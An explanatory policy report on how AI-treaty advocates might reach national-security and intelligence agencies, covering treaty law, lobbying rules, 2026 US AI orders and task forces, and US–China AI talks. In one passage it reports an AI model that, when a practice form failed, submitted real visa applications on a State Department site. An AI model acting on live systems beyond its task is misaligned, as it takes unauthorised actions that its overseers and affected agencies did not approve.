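# National-security officials and intelligence agencies as channels for an international AI treaty

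## Why treaty advocates turn to security agencies, and how they can reach them

Advocates of an international AI treaty want a binding agreement between states to limit or supervise the development of the most capable AI systems. No such agreement is in force. Most advocates want to prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, at least until researchers know how to keep it under control. They campaign mostly in legislatures, newspapers and public meetings. Some also try to reach presidents and prime ministers through security agencies (intelligence services, defence ministries and the government bodies that coordinate them) or through former heads of those agencies.

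Treaty advocates take the idea of turning to security agencies from nuclear arms control. American and Soviet leaders did not trust each other, but they could still sign limits on missiles because each side had satellites and listening posts to check on the other, and because US senators could ask generals and intelligence chiefs whether the country would be safe. An AI treaty between the United States and China would also start from very little trust.

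### What an AI treaty would have to do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a proposed agreement article by article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other states join. AI improves because developers use more computation and find better algorithms. The draft limits both, since progress could continue through one if only the other were limited.

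The limit on computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. Coalition members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to open their code and data to review, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Below 10^22, nobody would need permission. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively.

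Governments can enforce such a cap only if they know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would therefore have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the banned level, while 100,000 would take less than three hours.

The plan limits algorithms by banning research that advances towards superintelligence, but this part of the plan is weaker. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the plan, Scher (2025) called checking compliance with the research ban one of its weak points.

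An Executive Council of the United States and China would run the agreement, and each would hold a veto. Even a surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the consent of both, so on paper either could refuse one on its own soil. Members could respond to a state that built superintelligence anyway with sanctions, then cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A state that wanted to leave would first have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

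The institute's earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a fifteen-seat council that voted by majority and an international agency that kept what it learned about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. In the later draft, the technical body passes everything to Washington and Beijing, and each runs its own verification effort on top of its existing intelligence services. This moves the judgement about cheating from an international secretariat to two national governments, which makes their security agencies far more important to the scheme.

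Neither text is a government's position. The earlier one was written by people who say they are neither policymakers nor versed in international law, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

### Who makes, approves and watches over a treaty

In the United States, security agencies have a say in a treaty well before it is signed. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), the part of its manual that governs treaty-making, forbids officials to open negotiations, or even exploratory talks, with another government until the Secretary of State or a delegate has authorised them in writing. The office that wants the talks must clear its request with the department's lawyers, its legislative affairs staff and any other agency that has a substantial interest in the subject. The manual gives Defense and Commerce as examples. Both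 would surely have such an interest in a treaty on AI chips, and the intelligence agencies very likely would too.

Officials must then decide whether the agreement has to go to the Senate as a treaty or whether the president can conclude it on the authority of an earlier treaty, legislation or the presidency itself. The factors they must weigh include whether the commitments affect the nation as a whole, whether Congress would need to pass new laws and how long the agreement would last. These three factors all favor submitting a permanent ban on private companies training certain AI systems as a treaty, so an agreement like the institute's would probably have to go to the Senate.

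Presidents could make smaller agreements on AI, such as a hotline or a joint declaration, as non-binding political commitments. These may not require any action by the Senate, according to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own non-partisan research staff. Congress would still hear of many of them, because the State Department must send it the texts of international agreements and of certain non-binding instruments, according to a separate Congressional Research Service analysis (2026).

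The Senate route is slow and gives opponents several chances to stop a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the Foreign Relations Committee receives the text first and can decline to act on it, in which case the treaty stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. If the treaty reaches the floor, a simple majority can amend it or attach reservations. The president can ratify it only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 senators can defeat it when all 100 are present. The executive can also withdraw from a treaty later, as it did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

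Once a treaty is in force, intelligence agencies do most of the monitoring, which means collecting and analysing information about what the other party is doing. Verification means judging from that information whether the party is complying. For arms-control agreements, the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on how far compliance can be verified. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the Secretary must assume that the other side could use every method of concealment that the agreement does not expressly prohibit. Another provision of the U.S. Code requires the Defense Secretary to alert the president to certain suspected breaches that threaten national security, after consulting the Secretary of State and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Lawyers would first have to settle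 whether a treaty about commercial AI models counts as arms control.

### Four things a security agency can give, and one it can withhold

The first is a credible warning. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Scientists and campaigners have been trying to change that in public, but they lack an intelligence agency's secret information about what rivals are building and its regular access to the president. The DNI is the president's chief intelligence adviser. But intelligence officers' job is to describe the world and leave policy to others. When a reporter asked James Clapper, then DNI, in 2010 about New START, the US–Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, he answered that the country was better off with it, "from an intelligence perspective only". A serving intelligence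 chief is unlikely to offer advocates much more than that. An agency that studied AI closely might instead warn that China is catching up and the United States should hurry.

The second reason is political cover. Any president who accepts limits on a technology in which the country leads will be accused of weakness, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own plan. The debate on New START shows how a treaty's supporters use military backing to answer that accusation. In her floor speech *New START Treaty*, Senator Dianne Feinstein (2010), then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, cited the unanimous view of military and civilian defence officials that the cuts would not weaken the American deterrent, and quoted two generals by name. During the negotiations she had warned both delegations how hard it would be to get the 67 Senate votes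 needed for approval. A week after her speech, the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. The vote does not show whether the generals' support secured that result, and Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had gone to Geneva with Feinstein and met the same negotiators, voted no.

Third, intelligence agencies assess whether a treaty can be monitored. Before the Senate voted on New START, they wrote a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint formal judgement, on whether they could monitor Russian forces under the treaty. Feinstein's committee held a hearing on the estimate, sent more than 70 written questions and concluded that the monitoring would be adequate. No agency has published such an estimate for an AI treaty, and senators would certainly ask for one.

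Agencies also have their own reason to want a treaty, because it gives them intelligence. Feinstein argued that inspections and notifications would teach them things about Russian forces that they could not otherwise learn. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START for the United States, described the loss of such monitoring in February 2026 testimony published by Senator Warren's office (2026). She said that nobody had carried out the treaty's monitoring arrangements since February 2023, and that the United States had been depending on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and interception, used without entering the other side's territory.

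The fourth is a private line to the rival. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and Scher and colleagues recommend setting up AI hotlines now and secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials later. A back channel is a looser line between rival governments, outside normal diplomacy. Intelligence services sometimes run one, and each side can use it to ask what the other might accept without committing itself. An American intelligence officer cannot open a back channel about a treaty on their own initiative, because the State Department bans unauthorised exploratory talks. In practice the officer would need the president's instruction, so convincing an officer is not enough to get an advocate a line to Beijing.

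Security agencies can also block a treaty, which takes much less effort than helping one. A department can hold up the request to negotiate or refuse a particular term. Feinstein explained that a broader exchange of missile-test data under New START might have obliged the United States to share information about its missile-defence interceptors, and that the Defense Department had not agreed to do so. The treaty does not require that broader exchange. Agencies can also sincerely report that they could not detect cheating. Because the legal standard assumes clever concealment, that finding alone could give 34 senators, enough to defeat a treaty, a reason to vote against it.

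None of this gives a department a formal veto. A president can overrule it, but must then seek a two-thirds vote in the Senate without its support, and opponents will call its officials as witnesses. Advocates also need more than one agency's support. When the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed START, New START's predecessor, it praised the intelligence agencies' estimate for openly describing their disagreements on major issues.

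### The routes open to an outsider

Serving officials are the most direct and least predictable route. Staff at the National Security Council or the Defense Department can read a paper, meet its author and, if they like the paper, introduce it into the interagency process for approving policy. But they can rarely say what they think of it, and they change jobs. After a good meeting, an advocate can realistically expect to know better which objections matter internally, and perhaps to have corrected some facts in a memo.

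Retired officials are freer to write articles, sign letters, testify and call former colleagues, who may well answer. But they no longer make decisions, and their knowledge of secret matters goes out of date. They also disagree with one another, so a campaign that recruits one should expect its opponents to recruit others. Two days before New START expired on 5 February 2026, three former national-security officials advised the Senate Armed Services Committee on what to do next. According to Defense Daily's *One-Year New START Extension May Not Be In The Cards*, two would not recommend extending the treaty, and the third, who had negotiated it, favoured a one-year extension.

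The congressional intelligence committees deserve more attention than campaigners usually give them. The law requires the president to keep them informed of intelligence activities, and their members can put an outsider's question to an agency and receive a classified answer. The Senate committee's work on START led to a secret report of more than 160 pages. A chair can also influence a treaty's terms before it is signed. Over lunch in Geneva, Feinstein, then the Senate committee's chair, told the chief Russian negotiator that she would have to assure her colleagues that the monitoring provisions were sufficient. The committee cannot send a treaty to the Senate floor, however, because that is the role of the Foreign Relations Committee.

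A campaigner without a security clearance cannot attend a classified briefing but can ask a legislator to request one. Asking takes little effort, and the briefing gives the agencies' own assessment to someone with a vote. However, the campaigner will never learn what the briefers said, which may have been that the danger is remote or that China would cheat.

Government-funded research institutes are a slower channel. Staff at the United States' federally funded research and development centres, including the Institute for Defense Analyses and several run by the RAND Corporation, see sensitive government data that ordinary contractors do not. The centres' sponsors set the questions and their contracts require independence, so an advocate cannot commission a conclusion from them. But if analysts there take up a method for counting chips or detecting a hidden data centre, agencies will treat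 it as a technical matter rather than a campaign demand.

Anyone can respond to a public consultation, so a single submission can get lost among the others. The White House science office received more than 10,000 responses when it asked for comments on an AI action plan in 2025. The State Department's manual provides for public comment on treaties only where the Secretary of State thinks circumstances permit, and negotiators may exchange drafts in confidence. A submission still puts an argument on the record, where a sympathetic official can later cite it.

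### The rules on contact

American law permits all of these approaches, but it attaches paperwork to several of them, and the paperwork is heavier for foreigners.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies to paid advocacy to "covered" officials, including the president's staff, senior political appointees, generals and admirals, members of Congress and congressional staff. Career analysts at intelligence agencies are normally not covered. An employee becomes a lobbyist after making more than one lobbying contact, if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for that client over three months. An organisation that employs lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, the threshold since January 2025. Public testimony, published articles and answers to an official request for comments do not count as lobbying contacts.

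The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers work for private foreign organisations as well as foreign governments. Any organisation that has its main office abroad, or exists under foreign law, is a "foreign principal". Anyone who acts in the United States at a foreign principal's request or under its direction, and tries to influence American policy or public opinion, must register with the Justice Department within ten days unless an exemption applies. The exemption most useful to campaigners is for agents of private foreign organisations who have already registered under the lobbying act. It does not apply when a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary of the work.

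Two further sets of rules bind current and former security officials. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in effect since June 2017, requires US security clearance holders to report continuing associations with foreign nationals that involve personal ties or obligations, and any contact with foreign nationals in which they exchange personal information. Casual public contact is exempt, but individual agencies can set stricter rules. Former intelligence officers must, for life, submit what they write about intelligence to their old agency before publication, under agreements they signed. The Supreme Court upheld such an agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), when it took a former CIA officer's book earnings because he had skipped the review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information.

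Suppose a non-profit in London, funded by private donors, hires two people in Washington to promote an AI treaty. They meet several times with staff of the National Security Council and the Senate Intelligence Committee, have coffee with an analyst who holds a clearance, and persuade a retired CIA officer to write a newspaper article. The meetings are lobbying contacts, and the two will probably pass the time and spending thresholds for registration. The non-profit is a foreign principal even without government backing, so registering as lobbyists also spares its staff from registering as foreign agents. It is less clear whether that exemption covers a pure publicity campaign, and a careful group would ask a lawyer before buying advertisements. The analyst may not have to report one coffee with a British visitor, but would have to report a friendship. The retired officer sends the draft to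 the CIA for review, which may last until after the news event that prompted the article.

All of this is legal, and both registers are public. With this audience, the public disclosure may matter more than the paperwork, because an opponent can look up the filing and tell a senator that foreigners are paying to slow American AI. If the British government had funded the work, the senator would also see the words "foreign agent".

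### What could show whether it works

No government has signed or dropped an AI treaty because of its security agencies' advice, so all the evidence about the strategy is indirect. Official documents and statements show what the agencies are allowed to do in AI policy, but much less about what their officials would advise a president in private. Campaigners report who agreed to meet them, but they have good reason to count a meeting as progress. Arms-control history includes both treaties and failed proposals, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. But the cases are few, and they concern weapons that governments owned, while private companies build most AI, as Scher points out.

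Survey experiments can measure how a general's endorsement changes public opinion, but not how it changes senators' votes. Engineers can estimate whether an intelligence service would detect a hidden data centre, though their estimates don't show whether the service would want to do that work. Arguments that security agencies would be harmful allies, for instance by turning a safety treaty into an instrument of rivalry, rest on reasoning about incentives that no agency's actions have yet tested.

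## Official documents and statements: what security agencies do in AI policy

During 2026 President Trump gave two American intelligence chiefs a formal role in AI policy. In June he told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does signals intelligence and code security, to decide which AI models are dangerously good at hacking. In October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI. These are now the clear people to approach for anyone who wants a security official to talk to the president about superintelligence. But their new work is almost entirely domestic, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American voice in the AI talks with China.

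### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computer networks. AI models had become very good at finding flaws in software. The best known was Claude Mythos, which could discover thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used programs. Its developer, Anthropic, delayed its release and gave a preview to 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence so they could start fixing the flaws, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Trump told several agencies to strengthen government networks within 30 days. He also had the Treasury form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would look for flaws, confirm them and distribute patches.

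Section 3 of the order gave the NSA a new role. Agencies had to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how capable an AI model is at hacking, and agree on a threshold. The NSA director decides which models are above the threshold, and are therefore "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other defence officials.

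The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. In the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. Breaking Defense instead described the 30 days as the period before publication.

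Trump gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up both the benchmark and the framework. Because the benchmark is classified, the public cannot see the threshold, and developers see their results only where officials think it appropriate. Critics object that a company cannot contest the label, although it can decline to share its model.

The NSA's test would be of limited use to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The draft caps training computation, which an inspector can estimate from the number of chips and the hours they run. The NSA measures a model's ability in one field, and can do so only once the model exists, at least in unfinished form. A system that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at AI research would worry treaty advocates more than most, yet it could fall below the NSA's threshold.

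The order does give a future treaty a source of expertise. If the arrangement works as designed, the NSA will have staff who regularly examine the most capable American models, and senators could question them about what such models can do. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it significant that the order gives this job to an intelligence agency instead of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian body that usually writes technical standards. The firm also warned that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American signals intelligence agency. Chinese developers would surely refuse, so a treaty could hardly use the NSA's benchmark as its common test.

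Section 3 ends by barring officials from reading anything in it as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release an AI model. This limits what agencies can do under that section, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a ratified treaty with the necessary legislation could also require licences. Still, the president signed a text disclaiming mandatory licensing in June 2026, and the institute's draft would in effect impose it by making developers get written approval from inspectors for medium-sized training runs.

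### How the order lost its stricter terms

An earlier version of the order would have given the government 90 days with a model. In May, Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar and still an outside adviser to it, reportedly led the opposition. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the bar on licensing. Sacks also secured the 30-day window and kept the framework voluntary, while others wanted it mandatory. He called the shorter window a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

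Axios relied on an anonymous source and did not identify the people who wanted mandatory testing, so its story doesn't show that the security agencies fought for such testing and lost. The story is still discouraging for treaty advocates. Trump cancelled a ceremony over a longer review of finished models. An agreement to stop training models would cost the companies far more, and opponents could use the same argument about China. The episode also suggests that an advocate who wins over the NSA director may still lose to one adviser with access to Trump.

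### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Clayton chairs. The name is confusing because Trump has directed the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (MeriTalk, 2026). According to the blog post *The Task Force Is Real* (White Rabbit Report, 2026), the order behind this change defines the new term as the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence. The Force therefore deals with AI in general, and an advocate who writes to it about preventing superintelligence in the campaigners' sense should define the word in the first line.

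The Force has four leaders, whose jobs CNA, the Singapore news channel, listed after their first meeting:

| Official | Government post | Job in the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; also runs the group on the White House Accord, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross |
| Emil Michael | Defense Department under secretary for research and engineering | Incident reporting and response |
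| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility |

The White House Accord is a voluntary safety pledge that the heads of leading AI companies signed in September. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Advocates hope to use this kind of access to a head of government.

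Clayton is an unusual spy chief, a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and then served as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. The Senate Intelligence Committee held his confirmation hearing only in July 2026. His approach to AI resembles American company law, with its disclosure rules, outside auditors and board committees, much more than arms control. Advocates may do better with him by explaining which facts companies should disclose and who would check them than by drawing analogies to missile treaties.

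Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period. Counting from that day, the Force has until 12 February 2027 to give the president recommendations on how to oversee the technology, although the charter allows an extension, according to the White Rabbit Report's summary of a POLITICO article.

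The Force also decided that day to ask the president's science advisers to study the risks of AI, according to Stan. Their report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The argument that developers could lose control of superintelligence fits most naturally under the last heading. Clayton said that Sacks, the adviser who had narrowed the June order, would lead a risk study, presumably this one. A White House account of the meeting, which Stan cites through Bloomberg, mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) likewise describes a task force using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

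Advocates do have a formal route to the Force. Trump said that it would reach out to public interest groups, consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. A non-profit that campaigns for a treaty can cite that promise when it asks for a meeting or sends a paper. However, no group has a right to an answer under the promise, and the Force can choose which groups it hears. The four leaders are also senior enough to be "covered" officials under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, so paid campaigners who meet them must count the meeting as a lobbying contact.

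Modest requests are probably the most promising. The Force has been told to keep America in the lead, so a request to endorse a halt would contradict its instructions. A paper on how to define a serious loss-of-control incident, or on what a developer should have to report about a large training run, would fall within the work Michael and the science advisers are already doing. Treaty negotiators would need the same definitions later.

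### What the Force has done since its first meeting

The Force's first case involved Anthropic, which had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the company reported the matter to the government (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

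The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate correction. Michael then took charge of designing a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and similar problems to the government. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during model training. These practices are voluntary, but Clayton said the next day that the Force was considering mandatory reports.

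The Justice Department has since formed its own task force. A departmental memorandum dated 13 October and published on 5 November names it as the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. The task force's members include the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the department's National Security Division, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). They will coordinate investigations and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche describing the aim as keeping the technology out of the hands of "bad actors at home or abroad". This gives the FBI a larger role in AI policy, investigating people who misuse AI.

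On 3 December members of the Force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the Accord. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarised these terms from a White House statement.

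None of this limits how much computation a company may use or counts its chips, so it does little of what a treaty would require. But if companies report incidents as Michael intends, the president's chief intelligence adviser will chair a body that regularly learns of models doing things their developers did not want. Scientists have argued for years that such events are early signs of a larger danger. Clayton could make the same argument to Trump, using recent American cases and confidential details. He could equally see the reports as proof that companies find and fix their problems, and Sacks's study may influence which view he takes.

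### The US–China AI dialogue and the incident channel

The AI talks with China grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York to prepare a summit. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also attended. Their agenda covered AI, tariffs and critical minerals, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com repost of an Al Jazeera report. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also described the AI exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

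President Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House described the results similarly but used the term "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to that wording. The American term is not a sign that the two governments are discussing how to prevent superintelligence.

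Bessent explained the purpose in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also wanted a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that they would keep competing and that their interests would not always coincide.

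Bessent and He Lifeng led the September talks, and Bessent has since spoken for the American side. Neither government appears to have named a permanent head of the dialogue. As late as 17 November, public statements did not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raised the same point and asked whether the text defines an incident. The theft of a model, an AI-assisted break-in and a market crash would each need different people on the channel.

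No account of these talks names an intelligence official as a participant. Intelligence officers would probably still have work to do behind the channel. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has described a case in which AI agents accidentally get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and the government responsible must convince the other that it has not launched an attack. A Treasury official could make the call but would depend on agencies such as the NSA to establish what had happened. The government receiving the call would ask its own agencies whether to believe it.

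The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation at the first formal talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024. By 2026 the Treasury had taken over, and the officials who negotiated with China about AI also negotiated about soybeans and tariffs. This change is relevant to anyone who plans to reach the negotiations through an intelligence agency. The Treasury also runs the clearinghouse under the June order, so it has its own stake in AI security.

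The two militaries hold separate talks through a working group on crisis communication, which first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The group does not deal with AI, but earlier military contacts show how the incident channel could fail. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then used it little. If either side closed the incident channel during a quarrel, the two governments could not use it if AI agents then caused a crisis.

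Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed that they had agreed on minimum guardrails. The Straits Times' more detailed reports do not support this claim, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation on the same day.

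Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Bessent's Treasury and Marco Rubio's State Department helped draft the latest curbs, and both men sat beside Trump at the meeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him freer to approve AI talks, but called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

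### What serving officials have endorsed

A security official who worries about AI doesn't necessarily support a treaty, though campaigners sometimes quote such worries as support for theirs. The official might see AI as a threat without wanting more oversight, want oversight without wanting developers to slow down, or want a slowdown without believing a treaty would achieve one.

Many serving officials call AI a threat, but they often mean AI in an enemy's hands. The June order is about hackers and foreign theft. The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2025 judged that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Officials who fear that outcome have a reason to speed up AI development. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* quotes Clayton's formal remit, which is to prepare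 plans for "SI-enabled threats". That phrase is broad enough to cover both a foreign hacker and a model that escapes its developer's control.

Support for oversight is also common now. On 17 October Clayton described the government's role as "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk. He said a company is responsible if its product breaks into somebody's website, and rejected the excuse that an autonomous system had acted alone. The president had cancelled a signing in May over a 90-day preview, so it was a noticeable change for his intelligence chief to talk openly of mandatory reports. But Clayton treats a misbehaving model much as a regulator treats a faulty product, which the maker must repair before carrying on, whereas treaty advocates fear a failure that nobody could repair.

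Clayton disagreed with them about speed. In the same interview he said that he wanted the government to be informed at each step while "not holding people back from making these developments". That position is hard to reconcile with an international halt, though he was not responding to a proposal for one. Trump had taken a similar position in September, when he agreed to the incident channel and said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

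No American official quoted here has called for a treaty. Bessent came closest when he endorsed talks with Beijing on shared risks, but he proposed only exchanging information and giving warnings. Xi's call to keep AI under human control sounds closer to the advocates' goal, but it didn't commit China to any limit that another state could check. Retired officials can speak more freely, and a few have signed public calls to prohibit superintelligence. Others stay close to current policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that the industry can regulate itself effectively if it works with government and others.

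The president's policy limits what a serving official can say in public, so an official's silence about a treaty mainly shows that they don't have permission to propose one. Clayton may or may not have private doubts about the race with China. For a campaigner, the useful part of his record is that he changed position. Within two weeks of his appointment, and after one embarrassing incident, he was considering a new obligation for companies.

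### British and Chinese agencies

Most of the British government's expertise on advanced AI is outside the intelligence services. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and studies how AI might assist attacks or escape human control. It cannot block a model's release. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it and put more weight on crime and national security. Its researchers publish much of their work, and advocates can talk to them at conferences, so the institute is much easier to approach than a secret service.

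GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, works on AI publicly through its National Cyber Security Centre. In 2023 the centre and the American CISA led work on guidelines for building AI systems securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines show that cyber agencies can agree on an international AI text fairly quickly. However, they are only advice to developers about protecting AI systems from attackers, and China did not take part.

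The most useful British statement for campaigners came from MI5, the domestic security service. In his annual speech on 16 October 2025, its director general, Ken McCallum, said that MI5 had to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He added that he was not predicting a Hollywood film scenario and was optimistic about technology overall, but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. He thus treated loss of control as a matter for MI5, separate from the use of AI by terrorists or hostile states. He described work for MI5 and its partners, and did not ask for a pause or a treaty.

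Britain and the United States declined to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. This objection could be read as a demand for a tougher agreement or as a polite excuse. Advocates who want help from MI5 or GCHQ would need to find out which, because ministers would look to those agencies for the missing security content.

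China's Ministry of State Security handles both foreign intelligence and domestic counterintelligence. Since 2023 it has addressed the Chinese public through a WeChat account. Its posts about AI warn people not to type state secrets into chatbots and to watch for faked videos and poisoned training data. Outsiders can learn very little from these posts about what the ministry tells Xi about superintelligence. Other bodies do the visible work on AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration writes and enforces many of the domestic rules, and the foreign ministry presents China's proposals for international governance.

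Western advocates cannot sensibly lobby the Ministry of State Security. Any contact would alarm their own governments and might ruin their access to American officials, who must report certain foreign relationships. The ministry's view of a treaty very probably matters, and if it does, Chinese scientists and officials will have to influence it from within.

### Whether any of these mandates includes a treaty

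Trump's June order assigns no one to negotiate with other states. It lists more than a dozen officials who must act or be consulted, including the heads of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, but omits the Secretary of State, whose department must authorise even exploratory talks on a treaty. Foreign countries appear in the order as adversaries. None of the Super Intelligence Force's four leaders is a diplomat, and the Justice Department's group exists to enforce domestic law.

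The dialogue with China is the only one of these arrangements that involves a foreign government. Its announced task is to exchange views, and the incident channel would carry warnings. Either could lead to firmer commitments. In November 2024, after about a year of contacts on AI, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement created no inspections and set no limit on civilian AI.

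Earlier American policy paid more attention to international rules. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden instructed the State Department to work with the Defense Department and others on a strategy for promoting international norms on AI. He did not ask for a treaty, but the memorandum shows that a president can make diplomacy part of a security document on AI by adding a paragraph.

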